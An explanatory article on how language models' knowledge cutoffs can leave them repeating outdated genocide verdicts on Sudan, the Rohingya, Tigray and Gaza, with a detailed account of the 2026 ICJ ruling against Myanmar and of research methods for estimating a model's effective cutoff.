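# Knowledge cutoffs and changing genocide determinations: how language models answer on Sudan, the Rohingya and Tigray

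## What is a genocide determination, and what is a knowledge cutoff?

A genocide determination is an official statement by a government that certain acts are, or are not, genocide. A knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) contains little or nothing. A model's answer can become outdated when a government or court rules on a question of genocide after the cutoff. On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague, ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. This was the first time the court had ruled that a state committed genocide, according to CBS News' *Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, U.N. top court rules*. If a model's training ended before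 that day, its training data shows the case as pending, at best. If a user asks whether the court has found Myanmar responsible, that data supports only the answer "not yet", which was correct until the ruling.

The same difficulty arises with Sudan, where the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have fought the army since April 2023, and with Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia where a war took place from 2020 to 2022. Several kinds of body reach conclusions about such cases, and these conclusions differ in weight. Governments make determinations. Non-governmental organisations and fact-finding bodies, such as UN missions, make findings. Courts issue rulings, which are binding. Here, "verdict" means any of these.

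### The definition, and the trouble with intent

The Genocide Convention of 1948 lists five acts:

- killing members of a group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- deliberately subjecting the group to living conditions calculated to destroy it physically, wholly or partly
- taking measures meant to stop the group from having children
- forcibly transferring its children to another group

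Any one of these acts is genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such. Without this genocidal intent, even killing on an enormous scale is not legally genocide. A state that has the intent can commit genocide without killing anyone, for example by preventing births within the group.

Perpetrators seldom write down their genocidal intent. Prospect's *Genocide, in all the circumstances* points out that a genocidal government is unlikely to announce that it is committing genocide. Such governments tend to use euphemisms, such as "clearance operations" in Myanmar. According to Just Security, an online law journal, intent can be proved either by direct evidence of a plan or by conduct from which genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference.

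The second route works by elimination. The judges ask whether any other explanation offered reasonably accounts for the evidence. If one does, the claim of genocide fails, however terrible the acts. Myanmar offered counter-insurgency, forcible displacement and collective punishment as explanations. According to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a law firm's summary, the majority of nine judges rejected all of these because none explained the evidence as a whole. The six dissenting judges, applying the same test to the same evidence, thought that the majority had not excluded the reasonable alternatives.

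Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, explains that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference, but the perpetrator can have other intentions too. A government can be fighting insurgents and also mean to destroy the group they come from. People often misread the formula on this point. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic agrees with this reading in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), and finds the amount of confusion about it "frankly astonishing".

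Before the ruling, there was good reason to expect the claim to fail. Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (May 2026) described the court's rules of evidence as "structurally designed to make genocide findings institutionally rare". That was a fair reading of the record. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia, the court held that members of the Bosnian Serb army had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but it did not attribute their conduct to Serbia. It found Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish the genocide.

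### Who gives verdicts

The bodies below answer different questions, so a statement that some acts "are genocide" means little until one knows whose statement it is.

| Body | Question it answers | Standard of proof | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Did a state break the Genocide Convention? | "Fully conclusive" evidence; where judges infer intent, it must be the only reasonable inference | Final and binding on the states in the case |
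| Criminal courts, such as the International Criminal Court (ICC) | Is this person guilty? | Beyond reasonable doubt | Conviction and sentence of that person |
| UN fact-finding missions | What happened, and which crimes may it amount to? | Usually "reasonable grounds to believe" | None directly; courts and governments may use the report |
| Governments | Will this government call it genocide? | No common standard | Depends on national law; in the United States, none by itself |
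| Non-governmental organisations | Do the facts, as the organisation documents them, amount to genocide? | Each organisation sets its own | None |
| Scholars | Do the facts fit the Convention, or a wider academic definition? | Argument and peer criticism | None |

The ICJ settles disputes between states and cannot prosecute individuals, as *ICJ*, from the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), explains. The November ruling therefore established Myanmar's responsibility as a state but did not decide whether any commander was guilty, as Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) notes. The court can report non-compliance to the UN Security Council but cannot otherwise enforce its rulings.

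Newspapers often confuse these roles. Deseret News correctly described the US determination on Sudan as a political act that does not bind other nations, but then imagined the world court finding the RSF guilty. The RSF cannot be a party to a case there because it is not a state. A case would have to be brought against Sudan, as former US war crimes negotiator David Scheffer recommends in *The Specter of Genocide Returns to Darfur*.

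It is not settled how far the two kinds of court share a concept of intent. Criminal courts look for intent in a person's mind, and a state has no mind in that sense. Opinio Juris' *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”* (2026) describes a dispute over this in the case The Gambia brought against Myanmar. The Gambia relied on the judgments of criminal tribunals, and Myanmar objected to carrying their reasoning over automatically.

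UN missions apply a lower standard of proof than courts and work faster. The mission on Sudan reported in February 2026, less than four months after the RSF captured El Fasher, a city in Darfur. It found "indicators of a genocidal path", which is a weaker claim than saying genocide took place. Such reports can later become evidence in court. The International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has separate parts on the weight of reports by the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar and by the IIMM. Akin describes how the court read UN reports together with witness testimony and satellite imagery. The court drew inferences more freely where Myanmar had controlled the information or shut investigators out, but it did not formally lower the standard of proof.

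Reports by non-governmental organisations carry less authority. Courthouse News reported that at the January 2026 hearings, Myanmar's lead counsel, Christopher Staker, warned the judges against assuming that such a report proves, or even supports, the fact for which a party cites it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the caution is sound because these organisations differ widely in their methods and access to witnesses.

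Governments vary the most in how they make determinations. In the United States, the Secretary of State usually announces a determination, and John Bellinger of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, writes that there is "no formal procedure" for reaching one. Nothing follows automatically from a determination. In 2004, when the State Department was considering whether to call the violence in Darfur genocide, its legal adviser told the leadership in a memo that a determination would have no immediate legal consequences for the United States, "as opposed to moral, political or policy" ones (National Security Archive, 2011). Lee (2025) wrote in *U.S. says Sudanese rebel force has committed genocide* that the determination on the RSF also had no legal implication by itself. The Treasury announced sanctions on the RSF's leader on the day of the determination, but as a separate measure.

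The British government declines to make genocide determinations and leaves them to courts. David Alton's briefing *Genocide Determination Bill* (2026) attacks that policy. Lord Alton sponsors the bill, which would let British courts make preliminary determinations, so his briefing is advocacy. He recounts that in 2016 the House of Commons voted unanimously that the group calling itself Islamic State was committing genocide against Yazidis and others, but the government did not accept the vote as a determination. The lack of a British determination is therefore poor evidence of what ministers believe happened in a conflict.

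Alton also distinguishes whether genocide has occurred from the earlier question of whether there is a serious risk of it. Under the ICJ's 2007 judgment, a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should have learned, of such a risk, even if there has been no verdict.

### Neighbouring crimes

Much of the change in official language is between "genocide" and three other labels. War crimes are serious violations of the laws of armed conflict. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, rape, deportation and persecution, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, in war or in peace. Ethnic cleansing means driving a group out of a territory. No treaty makes it a separate crime, but the acts involved are usually crimes under one of the other labels. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that the specific intent required by the Convention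 sets genocide apart.

One massacre can fit several of these labels. The UN mission on Sudan called individual acts at El Fasher war crimes and crimes against humanity, and added that their scale, systematic nature and cumulative effect might "indicate a path to genocide". When a body changes its label, it has often changed its conclusion about purpose while its account of the acts has stayed much the same. The US government, for example, changed its label for Sudan from war crimes and ethnic cleansing in December 2023 to genocide in January 2025. Cohen and Shany (2026) argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* that the ICJ's approach makes it difficult to tell ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity and genocide apart.

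Two bodies can also use different labels for the same campaign without contradicting each other. The United States called the violence in Darfur genocide in 2004. In October 2025 an ICC chamber convicted a militia leader of crimes against humanity and war crimes committed there in 2003 and 2004. The American statement was about the whole campaign, while the court judged only one man's acts.

A ruling that genocide was not proved does not clear anyone of other crimes. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that the ICJ's jurisdiction in the Myanmar case covered only genocide, so other crimes have to go to other forums. In *Croatia v. Serbia*, the court found that both sides had committed serious crimes, including killings, but dismissed both states' genocide claims because neither had proved genocidal intent.

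### Training, cutoff and retrieval

To train a language model, a developer gathers a very large body of text (web pages, books, news, reference works) and runs software that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of that text. Later rounds of training shape how it answers. When training ends, the weights stop changing. The model's stored knowledge is whatever it can produce from those weights without looking anything up. It contains no dated entry for the Myanmar case that the developer could replace when the court rules.

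Developers usually state the cutoff as a month and a year. They release the model some months later, and people use it for months or years after that, so users often ask questions long after the cutoff. On a particular subject, the model's answers may be current only to an earlier date, called the effective cutoff.

Many chatbots can also search. The system turns the question into a query, fetches documents and adds passages from them to the model's input alongside the question. The answer the model writes from this input is called a retrieval-augmented answer. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so if the user switches search off and asks again, the model has only its stored knowledge to draw on. When search is available, the quality of the answer depends on whether the system searches and on source selection, meaning which of the available documents it retrieves, relies on and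 cites.

### Events, evidence and verdict

An answer about genocide can go out of date because the events, the evidence or the verdict has changed. In the Rohingya case, the verdict changed even though what soldiers did in the villages in 2017 did not. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), Myanmar's operations began on 25 August 2017, The Gambia filed its case in November 2019, and the court ruled seven years later. A model with a cutoff in early 2019 would have no ICJ case in its training data, while one with a cutoff in mid-2026 could have data showing the case still in deliberation. Both accounts were accurate at the time. Regan's *UN top court finds Myanmar guilty of committing genocide against Rohingya minority* notes that the United States and Canada had called the atrocities genocide before the court did, so an answer can be out of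 date about the court's ruling but still correct about the US position.

In Sudan, the events, the evidence and the label have all changed at around the same time. Secretary of State Antony Blinken explained the change of label in January 2025 by citing the conflict's escalation and more recent reporting. El Fasher fell nine months later. A model with a cutoff in the summer of 2025 could state the American determination correctly but have no information about the massacre there, which the UN mission later investigated.

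A verdict can also depend on how the deciding body assesses the evidence. Milanovic thinks that in the Myanmar ruling the court kept its definition of genocidal intent and its high standard of proof, but assessed the evidence much more flexibly than in the Bosnian and Croatian cases. If he is right, a stricter majority might have reached the opposite result on the same evidence.

These gaps lead to different mistakes. If a model's training data doesn't cover the events, the model will give a wrong or empty account of what happened, and a reader who follows the news may well notice. If only the determination is missing, the model can describe the killings, the expulsions and the legal test correctly but still report the case as undecided. That mistake is harder to catch because the rest of the answer is accurate.

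## What has been decided about Sudan, the Rohingya and Tigray, by whom and when?

By December 2026, an international court had ruled on genocide in only one of the three cases. On 19 November, the ICJ found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. The US government has determined that genocide occurred in Sudan, and UN investigators have come very close to the same conclusion. In Tigray, the US government and a UN commission reported war crimes and crimes against humanity but not genocide. The New Lines Institute, a think tank in Washington, has made the fullest argument that genocide occurred there. The table also covers Gaza because much of the research on chatbots and genocide is about it.

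| Date | Body | Label | Group | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sudan** | | | | |
| December 2023 | US Secretary of State | War crimes (army and RSF); crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing (RSF and allied militias) | Masalit and other civilians | None by itself |
| 7 January 2025 | US Secretary of State | Genocide (members of the RSF and allied militias) | Not named: "certain ethnic groups" | None by itself |
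| February 2026 | UN fact-finding mission for Sudan | "Hallmarks of genocide" | Zaghawa and Fur in El Fasher | None directly |
| July 2026 | UN fact-finding mission for Sudan | Further evidence for the February finding | Civilians in El Fasher | None directly |
| July 2026 | Amnesty International | Ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity | Civilians in Sudan | None |
| **Rohingya** | | | | |
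| August 2018 | UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar | Grounds to investigate and prosecute generals for genocide | Rohingya | None directly |
| 21 March 2022 | US Secretary of State | Genocide and crimes against humanity | Rohingya | None by itself |
| 19 November 2026 | ICJ | Genocide, committed by the state | Rohingya in northern Rakhine State | Final and binding on Myanmar and The Gambia |
| **Tigray** | | | | |
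| September 2022 | UN commission of experts on Ethiopia | War crimes and crimes against humanity | Mainly Tigrayans | None directly |
| 20 March 2023 | US Secretary of State | War crimes (all sides); crimes against humanity (Ethiopian, Eritrean and Amhara forces); ethnic cleansing (Amhara forces) | Mainly Tigrayans | None by itself |
| June 2024 | New Lines Institute | Genocide, on a "reasonable basis to believe" | Tigrayans | None |
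| **Gaza** | | | | |
| September 2025 | UN commission of inquiry | Genocide | Palestinians in Gaza | None directly |
| Pending | ICJ | No ruling on the merits | Palestinians in Gaza | None yet |

### Sudan

The United States made its determinations on Sudan in two stages. In December 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken concluded that members of both the Sudanese army and the RSF had committed war crimes, and that members of the RSF and allied Arab militias had also committed crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing. On 7 January 2025 Blinken, in *Genocide Determination in Sudan and Imposing Accountability Measures*, restated those conclusions and added that "members of the RSF and allied militias have committed genocide in Sudan". He cited the murder of men and boys, including infants, on an ethnic basis, the rape of women and girls from particular ethnic groups, attacks on people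 fleeing, and the blocking of supplies to those who stayed.

The US genocide determination on Sudan covers members of the RSF and its allies, while the United States still describes the army's conduct as war crimes. Blinken identified the victims only as "certain ethnic groups", although in December 2023 he had described attacks on the Masalit, a non-Arab people of West Darfur. He also did not explain why he concluded that the acts showed an intent to destroy a group, so outsiders can check the acts against other reporting but cannot examine his reasoning on intent.

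The RSF rejected the American measures of that day, which included sanctions on its leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo (known as Hemedti), and on seven RSF-owned companies in the United Arab Emirates. The Trump administration, which could have dropped the determination because it is a political act, reaffirmed it in April 2025.

The UN Human Rights Council set up its fact-finding mission for Sudan in October 2023. The mission's February 2026 report focuses on El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, which the RSF besieged for about 18 months and captured in late October 2025. According to a UN News story carried by allAfrica, the mission found that the RSF had committed at least three of the Convention's five acts: killing, causing serious bodily and mental harm, and deliberately imposing conditions of life calculated to physically destroy the group. The evidence for the third act includes the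 siege, during which the RSF progressively cut off food, water, medical supplies and aid.

The mission's finding on intent was stronger than its best-known phrases suggest. Using the same formula as the ICJ, it concluded that genocidal intent was "the only reasonable inference" from the pattern of ethnically targeted killings, sexual violence, destruction and public calls to eliminate non-Arab communities. Survivors said fighters asked whether anyone present was Zaghawa and threatened to kill all the Zaghawa they found. RSF fighters selected Zaghawa and Fur women and girls for sexual violence and often spared women they took to be Arab. Mona Rishmawi, a member of the mission, said the RSF had meant to destroy the city's Zaghawa and Fur communities, in whole or in part.

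The mission therefore found every element of genocide that the Convention requires. Its members still spoke cautiously of "hallmarks of genocide" and of an operation with the "defining characteristics" of genocide, and did not declare outright that the RSF had committed it. This caution suits a body that cannot settle anyone's liability. UN investigators inferred genocidal intent at El Fasher, but no court has yet tested that inference.

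The American determination and the UN finding also cover different events. Blinken made his determination nine months before El Fasher fell, so it does not cover the massacre there. The UN mission's conclusion on intent concerns the Zaghawa and Fur in El Fasher. The mission linked the violence there to earlier attacks on other non-Arab communities, calling it "an aggravation of earlier patterns", but did not extend its inference of intent to the whole war. The claim that "the US and the UN have both found genocide in Sudan" therefore merges two conclusions about different victims and overstates the UN's wording.

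The mission reported again on 8 July 2026. allAfrica's *'El Obeid Must Not Become the Next Crime Scene' Warn UN Investigators* (2026), another UN News story, says the report adds further evidence on sexual violence, forced disappearances, detention and mass killings to the earlier findings. By the UN's count, the RSF had killed more than 6,000 people in three days as it took El Fasher. The RSF had since encircled El Obeid, the capital of North Kordofan, and the investigators warned that it was using the same tactics there. Two days before the report, the Human Rights Council had adopted a resolution extending the mission's investigation to abuses in El Obeid, so further findings on Sudan are likely.

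Also in July 2026, Amnesty International reported ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity in Sudan. Using those labels does not mean that it ruled out genocide.

No court has decided whether the RSF committed genocide in the current war. In March 2025, Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates at the ICJ, accusing it of complicity in genocide against the Masalit by supporting the RSF. The court removed the case from its list two months later without ruling on whether genocide had occurred, because the Emirates had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation that excludes the court's jurisdiction.

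### The Rohingya before the ruling

Official language on the Rohingya grew stronger between 2017 and 2022. In November 2017, three months after the military operations began, the US government called them ethnic cleansing. In August 2018 the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded that there was enough information to investigate and prosecute senior generals for genocide. It found reasonable grounds to conclude that factors pointing to genocidal intent were present, but left the question of guilt to a competent court. The Canadian House of Commons voted the following month to recognise the crimes as genocide. On 21 March 2022, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that the United States had determined that members of Myanmar's military had committed genocide and crimes against humanity.

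The case that The Gambia brought against Myanmar in November 2019 has produced two decisions. In January 2020, the court unanimously ordered provisional measures, which are temporary instructions to protect the rights at stake until judgment. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, the judges told Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts, preserve evidence and report every six months. In July 2022, the court confirmed by fifteen votes to one that it had jurisdiction. Neither decision settled whether genocide had taken place, though people can easily mistake them for a verdict. The court held three weeks of hearings on that question in January 2026, after which the judges began to deliberate.

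### What the ICJ found

*World Court Finds Myanmar Violated Genocide Convention* (Hanson, 2026) quotes the court's summary of its finding that Myanmar "committed genocide against the Rohingya group" in its 2017 military operations in northern Rakhine State. Human Rights Watch (2026) says the ruling covers operations in 2016 and 2017, which matches the period of The Gambia's allegations but is wider than the court's wording. The judges treated earlier military operations against the Rohingya as background from which they could infer the intent behind the acts of 2017.

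The judges thought the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths, but they did not set a total. WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026) reports that they also cited estimates of up to 2,109 deaths among children under five. They found that Myanmar's forces had burned all or part of about 392 villages. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

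Most news reports gave a single vote, nine to six, but the judges voted separately on each claim. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide drawn only from the judgment and the joint dissent, gives these results:

- Myanmar committed genocide: nine to six
- Myanmar failed to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks: nine to six
- Myanmar failed to punish those responsible: eleven to four
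- Myanmar failed to pass the laws that the Convention requires: fourteen to one
- Myanmar did not directly and publicly incite private persons to commit genocide: fourteen to one

The court also found that Myanmar had breached the 2020 order to preserve evidence.

The Gambia lost its claim on incitement and failed to prove one of the four kinds of genocidal act it had alleged. Aceris Law explains that the judges found killing, serious bodily and mental harm, and measures to prevent births, but did not find that Myanmar had deliberately imposed conditions of life calculated to destroy the group. The UN mission for Sudan did find that act, among others, at El Fasher.

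The judges did not count forced displacement in itself as serious harm under the Convention, but said its circumstances could qualify if they left victims with a grave and long-term disadvantage in leading normal lives. The circumstances they mentioned were the separation of families, the dangerous journeys, the destruction of homes and the inability to return.

### How the judges inferred intent

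The court treated the Rohingya of Myanmar as a protected ethnic group because of their language, culture, institutions, self-identification and treatment by the state. An intent to destroy a group "in part" must concern a substantial part of it. The judges held that the Rohingya in northern Rakhine State, who numbered about 815,000 before the operations, met this requirement on numbers alone.

They then interpreted the destruction of a group as covering more than killing or physically injuring its members. The Convention itself lists the forcible transfer of children, which can end a group's existence without any deaths. The court applied this reading only to the acts the Convention lists, so destroying cultural heritage alone would still not be genocide.

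To establish purpose, the judges assessed many kinds of evidence together. Akin reports that they rejected the idea that a court must first identify a rigid or uniform pattern of conduct before it can infer intent. The judgment itself, the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2026), groups the relevant factors under four headings:

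- the general context, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forcible displacement
- the selective targeting of the Rohingya, including the razing of their villages and the organised resettlement of other communities on the land
- acts that violated the foundations of the group, namely sexual violence and the targeting of children
- the systematic nature and scale of the conduct

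Several of these factors, such as discrimination and hate speech, are not on the Convention's list of genocidal acts. The judges used them as evidence of why soldiers killed and raped. The incitement claim failed, for example, but the judges found that the military had organised a coordinated Facebook network that portrayed the Rohingya as a threat, and they counted this as evidence of intent.

Finally, the court tested Myanmar's other explanations. It accepted that an insurgent group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), had attacked at least 30 security posts on 25 August 2017, and that credible evidence implicated the group in violence against civilians. It did not accept that counter-insurgency explained what followed. The court's president, Yuji Iwasawa, listed conduct that did not fit that aim: the execution of men and boys, widespread sexual violence, the targeting of babies,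 the methodical burning of villages and attacks on people as they fled. On collective punishment, Regan quotes him as saying that the atrocities "went well beyond what would be required to punish the population". The court also found that forcible displacement was not a sufficient explanation. The attacks on people who were already leaving are hard to explain if the army wanted only to drive them out.

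Milanovic points out on EJIL: Talk! that the great majority of the violence was against people already in the military's power, so the judges seldom had to decide, as they would in many wars, whether soldiers had been attacking a lawful target. They still said that a killing can count as an act of genocide even if the laws of war permit it, though compliance with those laws may be relevant to intent.

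The court found the UN mission's factual reports generally reliable because of the mission's methods and corroboration. It gave no evidential value to anyone else's legal conclusions, including the mission's 2018 conclusion, and reached its own.

### The dissent

The six judges who voted against the finding of genocide wrote a joint opinion. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they did not think an intent to destroy the group was the only reasonable explanation of the evidence. They considered forced displacement and collective punishment each to be a reasonable alternative. According to Akin, they also thought the majority had lowered the threshold of proof by relying cumulatively on contextual material.

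The two sides disagreed more about the evidence than about the definition of genocide. Both accepted that genocidal intent can exist alongside other aims. Klamberg thinks courts need a method for testing whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation, and whether that explanation, if true, would exclude genocidal intent.

Outside the court, Cohen and Shany argue that the majority's approach blurs the line between genocide and related crimes, and they doubt that this will strengthen the protection the Convention gives. Their criticism and the dissent are good reasons to describe the ruling as contested, but a ruling by nine votes to six binds Myanmar as fully as a unanimous one.

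### Myanmar's reply and what remains open

Myanmar denied genocide throughout the case and rejected the judgment the day after the court issued it. The Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar dismisses the U.N. court's ruling on its responsibility for Rohingya genocide* (2026) quotes the president's spokeswoman, Khine Khine Soe, who called the decision unfair and stressed that not all 15 judges had agreed. Outlook India's *Myanmar Calls ICJ Genocide Ruling ‘Unfair’* notes that this was a complaint about the vote, not a defence on the facts.

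President Min Aung Hlaing, who was commander-in-chief in 2017, spoke the following week. The judgment's section on hate speech discusses him by name. Ajker Patrika's *Myanmar defies ‘inappropriate’ parts of genocide ruling*, which relays a BBC report based on Myanmar's state media, reports that he promised appropriate measures but refused to comply with parts of the ruling that Myanmar considers unacceptable, without specifying which. He also complained that the word "genocide" had severely damaged the country's image.

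The judgment binds The Gambia and Myanmar, as Mail & Guardian reports. Eleven other states intervened in the case on how to interpret the Genocide Convention, and Human Rights Watch explains that the court's interpretation of those points binds them too. Some early coverage overstated whom the ruling binds. WGCU, for example, reported a human rights lawyer's explanation that it binds every state that has ratified the Convention.

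The finding of genocide is final, but the case continues. The court ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects and prosecute them where the evidence warrants it, change its laws, allow displaced Rohingya to return safely, and pay compensation where restitution is impossible. Myanmar has two years to report on restitution and propose compensation, and the court will deal with the amount later. An answer about what Myanmar owes could therefore go out of date while the answer about genocide stays correct.

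Enforcement is uncertain. Human Rights Watch notes that the UN Security Council has never used its power to enforce an ICJ judgment. China, which can veto enforcement, has raised concerns about judicial overreach, and the Chinese judge voted in Myanmar's favour on all but one count.

The ruling also does not cover more recent events in Rakhine State. Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation, has concluded that the military continues to commit war crimes against the Rohingya, as well as the crimes against humanity of apartheid, persecution and deprivation of liberty. The organisation also accuses the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group that now controls most of the state, of war crimes, forced labour and arbitrary detention.

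### Tigray

The official findings on Tigray do not include genocide. In the war of 2020 to 2022, Ethiopian federal forces, helped by Eritrean troops and fighters from the neighbouring Amhara region, fought Tigrayan forces. The UN Human Rights Council created the International Commission of Human Rights Experts on Ethiopia in December 2021. In September 2022 the commission reported reasonable grounds to believe that federal forces and their allies had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity, and that Tigrayan forces had committed war crimes.

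That result is less informative than it may seem, because UN investigators could never examine intent with full access to the places and witnesses. Ethiopia rejected the commission's work and did not let its investigators travel beyond the capital, Addis Ababa. The mandate then lapsed in October 2023, when no state proposed to renew it.

Blinken announced the American determination on Tigray on 20 March 2023. He concluded that all sides had committed war crimes, and that Ethiopian, Eritrean and Amhara forces had also committed crimes against humanity, including murder, rape and persecution. He also found that Amhara forces had carried out ethnic cleansing in western Tigray. Ethiopia's foreign ministry called the statement inflammatory. Blinken did not announce any conclusion about whether the crimes amounted to genocide. The United States has made no determination of genocide in Tigray, but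 it would be misleading to write that it has ruled genocide out.

In June 2024, the New Lines Institute went further, arguing in its report *Genocide in Tigray* that there was a reasonable basis to believe that Ethiopian, Eritrean and Amhara forces had committed genocide against Tigrayans. It identified four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, all except the forcible transfer of children, and urged states to take Ethiopia to the ICJ. The report makes a serious legal argument, but it has no official standing, and "a reasonable basis to believe" is a much lower standard than the fully conclusive evidence the court requires. A language model that presents the report's conclusion as settled is overstating it, but omitting the report may give readers the impression that nobody has made a detailed legal case for genocide.

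### Gaza

In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a more direct finding than the Sudan mission's five months later. Israel rejected it. South Africa had already brought a case against Israel at the ICJ on 29 December 2023, and the court has ordered provisional measures but has not ruled on whether genocide occurred. According to JNS's *World Court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*, Israel rejected the allegations in its March filing and argued that its campaign targeted Hamas and other terrorist groups. The Myanmar ruling will affect how both sides argue about intent, but Akin cautions that it is not enough to predict the outcome. South Africa's written reply is due on 22 November 2027 and Israel's response on 22 May 2029, so a ruling before the second half of 2029 is unlikely.

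## Why does a model without search repeat an old verdict?

A model without search can repeat an old verdict for three different reasons:

- A government or court announced the new verdict after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the training data does not contain it.
- The announcement came before the cutoff, but the training data contains far more text from before the announcement, and the older verdict still dominates the model's answers.
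- The model learned both verdicts and can produce either, but it has no reliable way to tell which is current or what today's date is.

All three causes can lead to the same wrong sentence, for example that the United States has not determined that the RSF committed genocide, but they have different remedies. Rewording the question can sometimes bring out a newer verdict, but only if the model learned it in training. No published study seems to have separated these causes for genocide verdicts, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from tests on news events, Wikipedia articles, office-holders, medical conclusions and financial facts.

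### The verdict came after the cutoff

The ICJ's ruling on Myanmar is the clearest current example. Anthropic lists June 2026 for all four current Claude models, most likely as their knowledge cutoff. The court ruled five months later, so without search those models could only guess at the outcome.

Anthropic has often given two cutoff dates for one model. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* explains that the training data cutoff is the end of the period the training data covers, while the reliable knowledge cutoff is the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data cutoff is July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025. The US determination on the RSF came on 7 January 2025, right at the end of the reliable period. In *Models overview*, a later edition of the same documentation, the two dates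 are five months apart for two of the three models and identical for the third.

The table below gives developers' stated cutoffs for a range of models. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and the GPT-5 date comes from *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026). *Re-Search* (2026) collected the other dates from developers' documentation.

| Model | Developer | Stated cutoff | Could the training data contain the US determination on the RSF? |
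|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | January 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | August 2025 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | July 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | About May 2025 | Yes |
| Gemma-4-31B | Google | January 2025 | Barely |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | September 2024 | No |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | June 2024 | No |

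Stated cutoff dates are approximate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and that only the release date sets a firm limit on what the weights can contain. An independent audit cited in *Re-Search* estimated an effective cutoff of July 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two months later than the developer's date. The knowledge of a model with a stated cutoff of late 2024 may therefore include the American determination of January 2025.

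### How researchers measure the effective cutoff

More often, the effective cutoff is earlier than the stated one. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" and defined it for each source of text, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely.

Their method relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (words or fragments of words), it is

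perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it) )

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. Text that closely resembles the training data has low perplexity.

The researchers collected a copy of each of the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each copy, dropped the most extreme values and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point is often broad, so they advise treating the cutoff as a range of dates.

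For models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, the low point was March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. For RedPajama, a model whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, the low point was in mid-2019, so the model matched a version almost four years older than that copy.

Cheng and colleagues could explain the gap because these models' developers had published their training data. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a 2023 crawl contains many pages last updated years earlier. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Developers use software to remove duplicates, but it misses many near-copies. Two copies of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty survived in one dataset because their footnote numbers differed, and RedPajama's data contained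 the article on the actor Adam Sandler ten times.

The same thing can easily happen with genocide verdicts. If other websites copied Wikipedia's article about the Rohingya in 2020, those copies still describe a case at its first stage, even if editors have since updated the original.

The models in *Dated Data* are now old, and its method needs token probabilities, which developers of closed models often do not provide. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), by van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, uses grammar to measure where a model's knowledge ends. They gave models a phrase such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether the most likely next verb was in the past tense ("was") or in the present or future ("is", "will"). The model's implied current year is the year in which the past tense stops being more likely. Across 13 models, this year differed from the training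 cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method.

That comparison is a little unfair to the older method because it counts every departure from the training cutoff as an error. Cheng and colleagues wanted to measure how far a model's knowledge of Wikipedia lags behind that cutoff, so some of the 2.71 years is that lag. When a model is asked about a verdict, the age of the facts in its answers also matters more than the tense of its verbs.

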